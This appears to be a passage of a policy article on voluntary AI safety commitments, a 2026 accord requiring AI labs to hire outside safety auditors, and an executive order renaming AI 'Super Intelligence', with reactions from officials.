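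Earlier promises of this kind have a mixed record. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies started a program called Responsible Care, which at first had no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. In 2023 the Biden administration got voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored the 16 companies on how far their public disclosures showed they had kept these commitments. The average was about 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. A company may have done more than it disclosed.

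The Accord now at least has deadlines. The six companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and they face January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If the auditors publish their findings, the Accord could produce the kind of outside evidence that the debate about AI risk lacks, though it still wouldn't address consent.

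### "Super Intelligence" as the official name

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House said the new name better captured the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" and mentioned gains in science and medicine (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Trump has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy".

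The order renames AI "Super Intelligence" but keeps its legal definition, as the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set, so the new name officially applies even to a spam filter. Existing laws and contracts keep the old wording, but the president's science adviser must propose a new definition to Congress.

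The change makes one of the critics' accusations harder to state, because in the government's vocabulary a call to ban superintelligence sounds like a call to ban all AI. Senator Bernie Sanders again urged Congress to pass such a ban in early December. The name could also help the critics by making ordinary software sound like what they are warning about. Trump said on December 4 that the technology "might be too super" at times and needed some care.

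Agencies still mix the two terms, sometimes on the same page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that from 2027 Congress would use the new name only for a frontier model that had reached or nearly reached superintelligence.
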